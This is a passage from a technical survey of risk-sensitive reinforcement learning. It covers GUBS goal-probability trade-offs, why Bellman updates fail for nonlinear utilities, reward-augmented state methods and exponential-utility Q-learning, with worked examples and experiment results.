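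| 30 | 0.81 | 0.73 | expensive |

The best action changes once the agent has paid 16.58. (The thesis lists K as 0.1 in this example, but the figure of 16.58 belongs to K = 1. With K = 0.1, the change comes at about 39.6.)

The agent does this because its utility applies to the total cost of the run, and 20 more units make less difference once the run has already cost 30. The behaviour resembles the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people stick with a project because of what they have already spent on it, but it doesn't come from a need to justify earlier spending. A designer who finds it unreasonable could make u linear, so that every unit counts equally. However, a linear u has no lower limit, so the designer would have to go back to a finite penalty for failure.

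To compute a GUBS policy, Freire and Delgado add the accumulated cost to the state. An action with cost c, taken when the accumulated cost is C, gives a reward of u(C + c) − u(C), and reaching the goal gives K. Over a successful run, these rewards sum to u(total cost) − u(0) + K because the intermediate terms cancel, and this sum ranks policies in the same way as U.

The algorithm needs whole-number costs and a cost limit. It treats any run that goes over the limit without reaching the goal as a failure. It works down from the limit to zero, finding the best action for each state at each level of accumulated cost. Every action raises the accumulated cost, so the algorithm has always computed the values it needs already. The table of states and cost levels can get very large. The river has only 500 squares, but with the experiment's limit of 1,000 the table has about half a million entries.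 The result is approximate because the algorithm ignores successes that cost more than the limit.

### An exact version

Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, removed the approximation for one family of utility functions, u(C) = exp(−λC) with λ > 0. They call this case eGUBS. If the agent has paid C and follows a stationary policy from then on, its expected utility is

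exp(−λC) × (expected exponential utility of the remaining cost) + K × (probability of reaching the goal)

with failed runs counting as 0 in the first term. As C rises, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same. Above some finite cost, which the researchers show how to calculate, the first term can only break ties. The agent should then follow a stationary policy that maximises the probability of success first, much like the dual criterion. The algorithm needs to consider accumulated costs only up to that point, and with whole-number costs the resulting policy is exactly optimal.

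The researchers tested eGUBS on a river where the agent also had a 1% chance of falling in at each move along the bank, so no route was completely safe. They set K to 1 and λ to 0.1. On the grid with 100 rows, the policy that put probability first succeeded with probability 0.961 at an average cost of 94.0. The eGUBS policy cut the average cost by about a third, to 61.6, and succeeded with probability 0.959. On a grid with 50 rows, the eGUBS policy reduced the cost from 47.8 to 38.7 and the probability of success from 0.921 to 0.917.

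The policy can be much smaller than the full table. On the longer grid, the agent had to track accumulated costs up to 123, but a policy that could change at only five well-chosen cost levels did almost as well as the best one. Crispino later added a search algorithm that avoids examining every state. This can be faster when the problem is very large or there is a good estimate of the remaining value, but otherwise the simpler method can be better.

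### Guarantees that hold in every problem

The group's later work, in Crispino's thesis and in a journal article, *GUBS criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2023), is about arbitrary trade-offs between cost and the probability of success. Crispino asks whether a designer can pick a fraction α and be sure, without knowing the problem in advance, that the agent will never prefer a policy whose probability of success is less than α times that of an alternative. Rearranging the GUBS bound gives the answer:

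K ≥ R·α / (1 − α)

With R = 1, setting K to 9 guarantees an α of 0.9, and setting K to 99 guarantees 0.99. Crispino compares GUBS with the older criteria on whether they provide this guarantee and whether they let the agent accept a very slightly lower probability of reaching its goal in exchange for a much lower cost.

| Criterion | Can trade a tiny loss of probability for a huge saving | Guaranteed α in every problem |
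|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of success | no | 1 |
| Dual criterion | no | 1 |
| Finite penalty | yes | none above 0 |
| Discounted cost | yes | none above 0 |
| GUBS | yes | any value below 1, set through K |

GUBS can also guarantee an α of exactly 1, but only if u is constant, in which case the agent ignores cost.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks when failure is very rare. If one policy succeeds with probability 0.999999 and another with probability 0.99, the ratio between them is about 0.99, so an α of 0.99 just allows the agent to choose the second, even though it fails 10,000 times as often. A designer worried about rare disasters would need an α extremely close to 1, and therefore a very large K.

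Roche and colleagues object that an operator cannot tell from K how often the agent will succeed. The river experiment supports them, since K = 1 gave no reason to expect a success rate above 96%. In their alternative, the operator sets a minimum probability of success, and the agent minimises the average cost of the runs that succeed. The best policy again depends on the cost already incurred, and the agent may have to choose at random between two policies at the start of a run.

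They tested this on 16 versions of the river and of a driving task in which a flat tyre without a spare is a dead end. Compared with the dual criterion, it reduced the average cost of successful runs by 10% to 50%, averaged over 20 minimum success probabilities. Much of this reduction comes from accepting more failures. In one driving task, with the minimum set at 0.02, the agent succeeded only 2% of the time, at an average cost of 28.4 instead of about 47.

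When failed runs are left out of the average cost, an agent can also lower that average by failing on purpose. Suppose half of all runs go smoothly and cost 10, and the other half are delayed and cost 100. If the minimum probability of reaching the goal is 50%, the agent can reduce its average cost from 55 to 10 by steering every delayed run into a dead end. A GUBS agent would finish the delayed runs, because it values a success that costs 100 more than a failure.

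## Why do ordinary value updates fail for most utility functions?

Suppose the delivery robot has a square-root utility function and must choose at the fork between a sure 6 and a 0.7 chance of 10. If it has collected nothing so far, it should take the safe route, which has an expected utility of 2.449 against 2.214 for the risky one. If it has already collected 20 in the same run, it should take the risky route, which has an expected utility of 0.7 × √30 + 0.3 × √20 ≈ 5.176 against √26 ≈ 5.099 for the safe one.

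The fork is the same state in both cases, with the same routes and odds. But the square root is much straighter between 20 and 30 than near zero, so the best action for a robot that already has 20 depends mostly on the average reward. The best action changes once the robot has collected about 1.44.

An ordinary agent keeps one value for each state and action, so its table gives only one best action at the fork. Suppose the robot is equally likely to arrive there with 0 or 20.

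| Rule at the fork | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always safe | 3.774 |
| Always risky | 3.695 |
| Safe with 0 collected, risky with 20 | 3.813 |

Choosing at random between the routes doesn't help, because the result always lies between the values in the first two rows. Only a rule that depends on the accrued reward can reach 3.813.

The Bellman equation works for average returns because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The agent can add the next reward to the value of the next state without knowing what came before. But the utility of a sum is usually not the sum of the utilities, so the agent also needs to know what rewards it has already received. With a square-root utility, for example, √(20 + 6) is about 5.10, while √20 + √6 is about 6.92. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues,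 2022) illustrates the role of past rewards with investment bankers before the 2008 crash. Many had a guaranteed salary and a bonus that depended on their results, so a banker who was already losing money could earn a bonus only by taking bigger and bigger risks.

Two possible shortcuts both change the problem. If the agent applies the square root to each reward separately and adds up the results, two rewards of 3 are worth 3.46 and one reward of 6 is worth only 2.45, even though the return is 6 in both cases. If it applies the square root only to future rewards, it takes the safe route no matter how much it has already collected.

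### Only linear and exponential functions always work

Dynamic programming starts at the last step and works backwards, keeping the best action in each state. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) studied this procedure for runs of a fixed length without discounting, where the agent knows all the probabilities. They proved that the only continuous objectives it optimises in every MDP are expected linear utility, expected exponential utility, and objectives that rank policies in the same way as one of these.

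The proof uses two properties that such an objective must have. One is independence, which is almost the same as the axiom of that name. In an MDP, the third lottery in the axiom's mixture is what happens if chance takes the agent to some other state. Only expected-utility objectives satisfy both independence and continuity.

*Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, an earlier paper by Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel on the same limitation, gives an example of an objective that fails this test. The agent wants the highest average return, but the return must be positive in at least half of all runs. It passes through one of two intermediate states. In one of them, the action with the higher average gives a return of 10 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise. The best policy without random choices takes this action. The agent reaches that state in only 20% of runs and has a 60% chance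 of a positive return from the other, so its return is positive in 52% of runs. If it reached that state in more than 25% of runs, the same action would violate the requirement. A calculation that works backwards can't account for this, because it chooses the action before the probability of reaching that state is known.

Defourny et al. also question whether an agent should use such an objective, because even when the agent knows which state it is in, its choice still depends on how likely it was to end up in a different state.

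The other property, translation, requires that adding the same amount to every outcome never reverses a preference. Here, that amount is the reward already collected. Every expected-utility objective satisfies independence, but square-root utility fails translation, as the robot's choice at the fork shows.

To see which functions pass, take an even chance of 0 or h, and let φ(h) be its certainty equivalent under a utility function f. If the agent has already collected x, both outcomes rise by x, and translation requires the certainty equivalent to rise by exactly x as well:

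½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h))

With the square root and h = 10, the gamble is worth a sure 2.5 to an agent with nothing, but a sure 4.75 to an agent with 20. To find the functions for which the equation always holds, Marthe and colleagues differentiate it twice with respect to h and then set h to 0. The result is

f″(x) = 4φ″(0) · f′(x)

Since φ″(0) does not depend on x, the ratio f″(x) / f′(x) must be the same at every x. This ratio, whose negative is the usual measure of risk aversion, is constant only for linear and exponential functions.

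With an exponential utility function, the reward already collected multiplies every option's expected utility by the same factor, so it cannot change their order. For example, if an agent has collected 20 and will collect x more, exp(−0.3(20 + x)) equals exp(−6) × exp(−0.3x). The agent can therefore learn exponential utilities with a modified form of Q-learning that doesn't track past reward.

The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every MDP. If a task gives its only reward at the end of the run, the agent has collected no reward when it makes each choice, so dynamic programming works for any utility function. Threshold utilities are not continuous, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but they also fail the translation test. For example, with a target of 8, the robot should take the risky route if it has collected no reward and the safe route if it has already collected 2. Discounting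 further reduces the set of utility functions that work, because an exponential utility then works only if the agent adjusts the function at every step.

Measuring a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. The expected square of the return, for instance, obeys a simple rule. If r is the next reward and Z is the return after it, then

E[(r + Z)²] = r² + 2r·E[Z] + E[Z²]

An agent can store the mean and mean square of the return for each state, update them together, and calculate the variance. Using these numbers to choose actions is harder, because the action that is best for the rest of the run may not be best for the whole run.

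### Why learning the whole distribution doesn't help

An agent that learns the whole distribution of future returns, an approach called distributional reinforcement learning, might seem able to optimise any objective.

At the fork, such an agent knows that the safe route yields 6 and that the risky route yields 10 with probability 0.7. This fully describes the future rewards, but not whether the agent has already collected 0 or 20. The agent still has to pick one route for the fork and pass that route's distribution back to earlier states. Marthe and colleagues proved their theorem for a version of the method that stores every distribution exactly, so more detailed estimates would not remove the problem.

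Learned distributions are still useful for evaluating a policy. A practical agent has to approximate them, for example with N equally likely values. Marthe and colleagues proved an upper bound on the resulting error that grows with the square of the number of steps and shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In a test with 70 steps and 1,000 values, the actual error was about half this bound. They also point out that distributional methods often learn more stably, which may explain the methods' good practical results better than any ability to optimise new objectives.

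### Adding the accrued reward to the state

The usual fix is to add the accrued reward, or stock, to the state, as with accumulated cost in GUBS. The fork with 0 collected and the fork with 20 collected then become different states, each with its own best action. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced this method in 2011 for a measure of the worst returns, and Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder later applied a similar idea to expected utility.

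Without discounting, the stock c simply grows by each reward. The best expected utility from state s with stock c satisfies

V(s, c) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, c + r(s, a))

and when the run ends, V is u(c). The utility function now appears only at the end, when the agent knows the whole return. Everything before that is an ordinary average, so the Bellman equation works again. *Risk-sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities* (2021) uses the same construction for systems in which the time between decisions varies. It charges nothing along the way and applies the utility function to the accumulated cost at the end.

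With discounting, rewards collected at different times have different weights. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, follow Bäuerle and Ott in updating the stock like this:

c′ = (c + r) / γ

Dividing by γ converts past rewards to their value at the current step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot starts with no stock and collects 20 at its first step. Its stock becomes 20 / 0.9, or about 22.2. If it then takes the safe route and collects 6, the stock and new reward add up to 28.2. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 25.4, the discounted return of the whole run (20 + 0.9 × 6).

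After t steps, the return of the whole run is γᵗ times the sum of the current stock and the future return. The agent doesn't need to know t if multiplying every return by γ leaves its preferences unchanged. The square root meets this condition because √(γx) = √γ × √x. The function 1 − exp(−0.3x) does not, because an agent maximising it is more cautious about large amounts than about small ones. Bäuerle and Rieder instead stored the discounted reward so far and the current discount weight separately. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that this removes the need for the condition, but it makes the state larger still.

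### What the larger state makes possible

Ávila Pires and colleagues combined the stock with distributional dynamic programming and worked out when this finds the best policy. The conditions depend on whether runs end within a fixed number of steps and whether the agent discounts. In the table below, x is the starting stock plus the return. A designer can set the starting stock to any number, so starting at −5 turns a target return of 5 into a target of x = 0. The last two rows apply the conditions to utility functions from the earlier examples, assuming returns under the square root are never negative.

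| Utility of x | Purpose | Finite runs, no discounting | Finite runs, discounting | Endless runs, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | highest average | yes | yes | yes |
| −abs(x) | land close to a target | yes | yes | yes |
| min(x, 0) | keep shortfalls small | yes | yes | yes |
| −x² | avoid large misses of a target | yes | yes | no guarantee |
| 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | beat a target | yes | yes | can fail |
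| √x | moderate caution | yes | yes | no guarantee |
| 1 − exp(−0.3x) | constant risk aversion | yes | no | no |

In finite runs without discounting, every expected-utility objective works. In endless runs, the proof also requires an upper limit on the utility function's slope. This rules out the square root, which is infinitely steep at zero, and the threshold, which has a jump. The proof does not establish whether this condition is strictly necessary, but there is an example in which the threshold fails.

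In one example, an agent can either wait for a reward of 0 or take a reward of 1 and end the run. Its goal is a discounted return above 0. Taking the reward one step later meets this goal as surely as taking it now, because discounting shrinks the reward but never to 0. Waiting therefore always looks as good as taking the reward, and an agent that breaks the tie in favour of waiting may wait forever and get nothing.

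For most of the expected-utility objectives in the table, the agent doesn't need whole distributions once it has the stock. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that it can use ordinary value updates with a redesigned reward. Without discounting, this reward is the change in utility at each step, f(c′) − f(c), which Freire and Delgado also used to compute GUBS policies.

Whole distributions do matter for some objectives outside expected utility. One such objective scores a policy 1 if its return is certain not to be negative, and 0 otherwise. Ruling out negative returns in this way violates the continuity axiom, but distributional dynamic programming with a stock can optimise the objective in finite runs without discounting. However, a policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of a negative return scores the same as one whose return is certain to be negative, so the objective can't rank policies when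 all of them carry some risk.

### Tests in gridworlds and Pong

To test these ideas in a learning agent, Ávila Pires and colleagues built DηN (pronounced "din"), a neural network that takes the state and the stock as inputs and estimates the distribution of future returns for each action. The agent then chooses the action with the highest average utility of stock plus future return. They first tried it in 4-by-4 gridworlds, training it 30 times for each experiment and varying the starting stock so that it would learn to act at many levels of stock.

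In one grid, the agent could earn 2 per step in one corner and lose 1 per step in another, and had to finish with a specified discounted return. Across eight target returns between −8 and 7, the average miss was at most 0.15. The same trained network worked for all eight because only the starting stock changed. In another grid, with a single rewarding square and a discount factor of 0.5, the agent learned to time its visits to that square so that its discounted return matched the target.

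A third grid had a safe exit worth 1 and a risky exit worth 3. The squares around the risky exit gave a reward of −2 with probability ½, but going to that exit was still better on average. The objective was conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst share τ of runs. An agent can maximise CVaR, even though it is not an expected utility, by choosing a suitable starting stock and then using the utility min(x, 0). When τ was small, the agent went to the safe exit, and as τ rose it went to the risky exit more often.

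In some runs, the agent got no reward, which was a mistake at every τ. Errors in its estimates could make every action appear to have exactly 0 utility, so it moved at random. Meanwhile, dividing by γ made its negative stock more negative at each step, until no future reward could make up the shortfall.

The researchers also asked the agent to finish as quickly as possible while keeping its total reward above a set level. At the most lenient level, the best route took 3 steps, with a reward of −2 at each. With a weight of 50 on shortfalls, the agent took 3.4 steps on average. With a weight of 500, it took almost 6 and usually avoided the low-reward squares, although the reward limit allowed it to cross them. The best policy is nearly the same for both weights, so the researchers attribute the extra caution to small estimation errors that the larger weight magnified. Setting a very large penalty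 for safety may therefore make an agent avoid harmless actions too.

The hardest test was the Atari game Pong, in which each player scores a point by getting the ball past the other. The agent had to reach a particular discounted score difference instead of winning by as much as possible. The researchers trained it 12 times and got the following averages.

| Requested score difference | Average result | Average miss |
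|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The agent came close to every target except 4. The researchers suspect that its training data included too few situations from which it could learn to win by that much. Winning four points quickly may also be harder than losing them.

The experiments shortened each game from 30 minutes to 25 seconds because of discounting. With γ = 0.997 and 15 actions per second, a point scored after 25 seconds changes the discounted total by only 0.32, and one scored after a minute changes it by 0.07. The results show that one network can pursue many targets in a short game, but they are weak evidence about long tasks. The experiments also don't compare DηN with other risk-sensitive agents.

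### Searching ahead from the current total

An agent with a simulator can plan only from the total it has collected so far, instead of learning values for every possible stock. Hayes and colleagues do this with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures by simulating many runs.

Each simulation starts from the agent's current state and moves down the tree, favouring actions with high average utility but also trying actions it has rarely taken. When it reaches an unexplored part of the tree, it adds a new action and then plays at random until the run ends. The algorithm adds the simulated future rewards to the reward the agent has already collected, applies the utility function to the total, and updates the averages along the path. After a set number of simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average utility, observes the reward and plans again.

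At the fork with 20 collected, simulating the safe route would give a utility of √26, and simulating the risky route would give √30 or √20. With enough simulations, the averages would approach 5.099 for the safe route and 5.176 for the risky one. The method doesn't need a Bellman equation for utilities because it scores only complete runs.

Hayes and colleagues call this version NLU-MCTS. Their second version, DMCTS, explores differently. For each action it keeps many running averages of utility, often 100, and adds each new result to about half of them, chosen at random. During planning, it draws one average for each action and picks the action with the highest draw. The averages for a rarely tried action differ widely, so the algorithm will sometimes draw one high enough to try that action again.

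They tested both versions on Fishwood, a small problem in which the agent spends each of 13 steps either fishing or collecting wood. Fishing catches a fish with probability 0.25, and collecting finds a piece of wood with probability 0.65. Each fish takes two pieces of wood to cook, and the utility is the number of fish the agent can cook. An agent with two pieces of wood and five steps left should fish, but it can work this out only if it knows how much wood it has.

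Both search methods did better than Expected Utility Policy Gradient, a learning method that also uses accrued reward, and DMCTS did best. C51, a distributional agent, failed to learn a consistent policy. The comparison with C51 was hardly fair, because C51 applied the utility function to each reward separately. Each reward was either one fish or one piece of wood, which on its own always had a utility of 0.

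In a larger problem, the agent controlled one of a city's power generators for 24 hours, with a storm making wind power unpredictable from hour 16. The objective combined cost, emissions and penalties for breaking the generators' limits. DMCTS reached an average utility of −1.54 × 10²¹, compared with −1.75 × 10²¹ for the policy gradient method and −1.80 × 10²¹ for NLU-MCTS. NLU-MCTS scored the total return but still did worse than the policy gradient method, so the way a search method explored also mattered. The search methods also had a simulator and trees kept from one run to the next, which the learning methods lacked.

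### The price of remembering

Marthe and colleagues note that methods with a larger state need much more computation in practice. The table can get very large even with whole-number rewards, as in the river problem. If rewards can be any real number, the table's size has no limit, and the agent needs rounding or a neural network. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey of this field, listed several methods with larger states for general utilities and for measures such as CVaR. One was a form of Q-learning, and the rest used dynamic programming or linear programming.

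More recent methods pass the stock to a neural network. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives it to both the network that chooses actions and the one that estimates returns. The starting stock also encodes the limits the agent must respect, so a designer can try different limits without retraining. This method uses an undiscounted stock, and the paper leaves open whether there is a principled reason to do so. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) builds on the framework of Ávila Pires and colleagues to allow more general discounting.

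A larger state is also harder to explore. A robot may reach the fork hundreds of times with nothing collected but never with 20. In Pong, random starting stocks were not enough, probably because they gave the agent too little variety later in the game. The researchers solved this by giving recorded sequences different starting stocks and recalculating the later stocks, which they could do because the ball's movement doesn't depend on the agent's stock. They could not reproduce their results without this step.

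The same trick should matter for unsafe actions. If a robot keeps separate table entries for each total and learns only from what actually happened, it learns nothing from a fall with 5 collected about the same action with 6 collected. It might have to fall many times to learn about one danger. If the chance of falling doesn't depend on the total, the robot can use one recorded fall to update its estimates for every total.

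## What does exponential utility make possible, and at what price?

An agent with an exponential utility function doesn't need to add its accrued reward to the state. Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed planning methods for this case in 1972, and exponential utility has been a standard choice for cautious agents since. It is harder to use when the agent discounts future rewards, when its runs have no fixed length, or when it has to learn from samples.

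### Turning a sum into a product

An agent that maximises the expected value of 1 − exp(−λG) is also minimising the expected value of exp(−λG). The risk parameter λ sets how cautious it is, and was 0.3 in the earlier examples. If r is the next reward and Z is the return after it, then

exp(−λ(r + Z)) = exp(−λr) × exp(−λZ)

Let W(s) be the lowest expected value of exp(−λ × future return) that any policy can achieve from state s. The reward r(s, a) doesn't depend on chance, so its factor can move outside the average:

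W(s) = minₐ exp(−λ r(s, a)) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′)

At the end of a run, W is 1. This is the exponential Bellman equation for returns without discounting.

At the delivery robot's fork, the safe route scores exp(−1.8) ≈ 0.165 and the risky route scores 0.7 × exp(−3) + 0.3 ≈ 0.335. The robot takes the safe route because its score is lower, and any reward already collected doesn't change that choice. Now suppose an earlier action gives a reward of 2, then leads to the fork with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends the run. To score this action, the robot needs to know only one thing about the fork, its score of 0.165. The action's score is exp(−0.6) × (0.9 × 0.165 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.137, which is equivalent to a sure return of 6.6.

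Taking logarithms turns these scores back into certainty equivalents. With V(s) = −ln W(s) / λ, the equation becomes

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) − (1/λ) ln Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−λV(s′)) ]

The ordinary Bellman equation has the average value of the next state where this one has its certainty equivalent.

When λ is small, the certainty equivalent is close to the mean return minus λ/2 times the variance. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation to choose λ. It measures the mean and variance of an ordinary agent's returns, then sets λ to some fraction of the ratio of mean to variance. The risky route has a mean of 7 and a variance of 21, so this rule allows at most 1/3, and 0.3 is near the top of that range. The right value also depends on the units. If rewards are counted in cents instead of euros, λ has to be 100 times smaller to produce the same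 behaviour.

### Why discounting makes the agent less cautious over time

With a discount factor γ, the product becomes

exp(−λ(r + γZ)) = exp(−λr) × exp(−λγZ)

The agent has to evaluate the next state with the risk parameter γλ, the state after that with γ²λ, and so on, so a single table of values is no longer enough.

The best action can therefore depend on the time. Suppose the robot has λ = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, and the two routes at the fork are equally good when the risk parameter is about 0.087. If the robot reaches the fork after 11 steps, its parameter has fallen to 0.094 and it takes the safe route, but after 12 steps the parameter is 0.085 and it takes the risky one. Discounting shrinks the stakes, and exponential utility is almost linear over small stakes, so the robot becomes less risk-averse over time.

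Stratton Jaquette proved in 1976 that some best policy stops changing after a finite number of steps, but Thoppe and colleagues note that this number depends on quantities the agent usually doesn't know. Some planning methods choose a cut-off, use the ordinary risk-neutral policy after it, and work backwards to find the earlier actions. These methods ignore any risk aversion remaining at the cut-off.

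### Keeping the risk parameter constant

In 1975, Evan Porteus studied a version of the equation in which the risk parameter stays the same at every step. For action values, it reads

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (γ/θ) ln Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−θ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′))

Here θ is the risk parameter for the next state's value, and it equals γλ at the first step. A single table is again enough, and at least one optimal policy is stationary. A robot with θ = 0.3 takes the safe route whenever it reaches the fork.

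This equation changes the objective from a static criterion, which calculates one certainty equivalent for the whole discounted return, to Porteus's nested criterion. A nested agent replaces the uncertain value of the next state with its certainty equivalent, discounts it, adds the reward, and repeats this one step earlier. For exponential utility without discounting, the two criteria are equivalent. With discounting, the nested agent is as cautious about a gamble 50 steps away as about one it faces now, while the static agent is less cautious about the later one.

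In the two-state example from the first section, with a discount factor of 0.9, the risk-neutral agent valued "risk" at 0.917 and accepted its 1% chance of entering the permanent bad state. Thoppe and colleagues solve the same problem for the nested criterion with θ = 0.1. Their calculation starts by assuming that the ordinary state is worth 0.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the bad state | −10 + 0.9 × (−100) | −100 |
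| Value of "safe" | 0 + 0.9 × 0 | 0 |
| Average exponential after "risk" | 0.99 × exp(0) + 0.01 × exp(10) | 221.25 |
| Certainty equivalent of the next state | −ln(221.25) / 0.1 | −53.99 |
| Value of "risk" | 1 + 0.9 × (−53.99) | −47.59 |

The better action is "safe", with a value of 0, so the assumption was correct. The 1% chance of the bad state accounts for 99.6% of the average exponential. The agent would take the risk only if θ were below about 0.0021.

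A static agent with the same initial caution (λ = 0.1/0.9) also plays safe at first, but after 38 steps its risk parameter has fallen to about 0.002, and it chooses "risk" at every step from then on. It is therefore certain to reach the bad state eventually, like the risk-neutral agent. Exponential utility only postpones the disaster until discounting gives it little weight. If the disaster would be just as serious later, a designer should either use the nested criterion or reconsider the discount factor.

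### How far apart are the two criteria?

Thoppe and colleagues prove that, for any stationary policy, the nested value never exceeds the static certainty equivalent, so it can serve as a pessimistic estimate of it. But the policy with the highest nested value may not be the best by the static criterion, and their counterexample shows how large the difference can be.

In the counterexample, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions and then visits a state that gives a reward of either 4 or 0. Action a gives no immediate reward and a one-in-two chance of the 4, while action b gives an immediate reward of 0.5 but only a one-in-four chance of the 4. The average total reward per round is 2 for a and 1.5 for b. With a risk parameter of 1 and almost no discounting, one round is equivalent to a certain reward of 0.68 under a and 0.78 under b, so the nested agent always chooses b. The static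 criterion depends increasingly on the average reward in later rounds, which favours a. Once γ is close enough to 1, always choosing a is better than always choosing b, and the gap grows without bound as γ approaches 1.

In this example, the gap grows as discounting gets weaker, even though the criteria agree when there is no discounting. This can happen because, however close γ is to 1, half of the total discount weight falls on steps where the static agent's risk parameter has dropped to less than half its initial value. Raising γ only delays these steps.

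The gap does close when runs end soon enough. Suppose that rewards are never negative and that every stationary policy eventually reaches a final state that gives no reward. Thoppe and colleagues prove that the best expected exponentials stationary policies can achieve under the two criteria then differ by at most K(1 − γ), where K is an upper bound on the expected number of steps left before the run ends. These exponentials lie between 0 and 1, so with K = 10 and γ = 0.99 the difference is at most 0.1. The result doesn't cover the two-state example, where the bad state has negative rewards and an agent that acts safely never finishes, or tasks in which every step has a negative reward, like those with dead ends. Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy and discount factor, the gap between the two values shrinks at least in proportion to the risk parameter as that parameter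 approaches 0.

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2025) treats the choice between the static and nested criteria as a modelling decision. A static agent may visit high-risk states as long as the risk of the whole run stays under control, which could be unacceptable in a safety-critical task. A nested agent avoids such states at every step, but it can be too conservative. It also doesn't maximise the expected utility of its discounted return, so the argument from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms doesn't directly support the nested criterion.

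### Learning when the average is inside a logarithm

An ordinary Q-learning agent can update its table after a single transition because its target is an average, and a single sample is correct on average. In the nested equation, the average is inside a logarithm. If the agent puts a single next state into the formula, the logarithm and the exponential cancel:

−(γ/θ) ln exp(−θ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)) = γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

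This leaves the ordinary Q-learning target, so the agent would learn risk-neutral values for any θ. In the two-state example, with the ordinary state still valued at 0, the target for "risk" is 1 after a safe step and −89 after a fall. These targets average 0.1, but the nested value is −47.59.

Thoppe and colleagues give two algorithms that avoid this. One keeps a second table, g, which estimates the average inside the logarithm:

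g(s, a) ← g(s, a) + β [ exp(−(θ/γ)r − θ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)) − g(s, a) ]

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ −(γ/θ) ln g(s, a) − Q(s, a) ]

In this two-timescale algorithm, the step size α has to shrink faster than β. Q then changes slowly enough for g to track it, so the agent takes the logarithm of an average rather than of a single sample.

The other algorithm learns x = exp(−(θ/γ)Q) instead of Q. In these exponential coordinates, the average is on the outside and one sample is enough:

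x(s, a) ← x(s, a) + α [ exp(−(θ/γ)r) × (minₐ′ x(s′, a′))^γ − x(s, a) ]

The formula has a minimum because a lower x is better. The algorithm needs one table and one step size, and updates one entry at a time. The two-timescale version, as Thoppe and colleagues write it, updates all of Q at every step, although they note that it could be changed to update one entry.

Both algorithms converge to the nested solution with probability 1, under standard conditions on the step sizes and the sampling. The proof for the two-table version follows the usual argument for Q-learning. Applying the nested equation to any two Q tables shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates lead to a single solution. For x, this shrinkage holds only for differences between logarithms of x, but the algorithm adds and subtracts x itself, so it needed a new proof.

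The sampling condition requires the agent to keep visiting every state and trying every action, including the unsafe ones. In the two-state example, the agent would have to keep falling, and someone would have to restart it after each fall.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026) later proved how fast the algorithms converge. Thoppe and colleagues had a rate for the two-table version when samples are independent, and for the other version only when the table has a single entry. The new results cover full tables and samples from a continuing sequence of experience. For both algorithms, the error after n updates is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many updates.

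This rate is similar to that of many ordinary learning methods, but its constant factor can be enormous. The proof for exponential coordinates relies on each averaged update removing at least a fixed fraction of the relative error. In the two-state example, that guaranteed fraction is about two billionths. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee useful accuracy within a realistic number of steps.

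Naskar and colleagues also tested both algorithms on a 4-by-12 grid with a cliff along one edge. Each move carried a penalty of 1 and a fall carried a penalty of 30. The agent had a 2% chance of slipping in the row next to the cliff, 80% in the middle row and none in the top row. Ordinary Q-learning took the short route beside the cliff. With θ = 0.0001, the algorithm in exponential coordinates behaved much the same. With θ = 10, both algorithms moved away from the cliff, and the two-table version varied more across ten training runs. At θ = 10, a loss of 30 multiplies the exponential by about 10¹³⁰, so the agent considers little besides the worst case. The test shows that the algorithms can produce very little caution or extreme caution, but not whether a designer can reliably get moderate caution.

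### When the objective is infinite

Many tasks end after a varying number of steps and have no natural reason for discounting. The static and nested criteria then agree, but the expected exponential can be infinite. Suppose each step costs 1 and the run ends after each step with probability 0.1. The run costs 10 on average. Its expected exponential cost is

0.1 × exp(λ) + 0.1 × 0.9 × exp(2λ) + 0.1 × 0.9² × exp(3λ) + …

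Each term is 0.9 × exp(λ) times the one before it. The sum is finite only if this factor is below 1, which requires λ to be less than ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1054.

| Risk parameter λ | Sure cost that is equally bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10.5 |
| 0.05 | 13.4 |
| 0.09 | 21.9 |
| 0.10 | 30.3 |
| 0.105 | 54.6 |
| 0.106 | infinite |

A small change in λ can thus leave a cautious agent unable to choose between policies. At λ = 0.106, policies that finish with probability 0.1 and 0.05 per step both have infinite cost, although the first is clearly better. With the robot's λ of 0.3, the probability of finishing would have to be above 0.26 at every step for the cost to be finite. Dead ends caused a similar problem for average cost, but here it occurs even though every run ends with probability 1.

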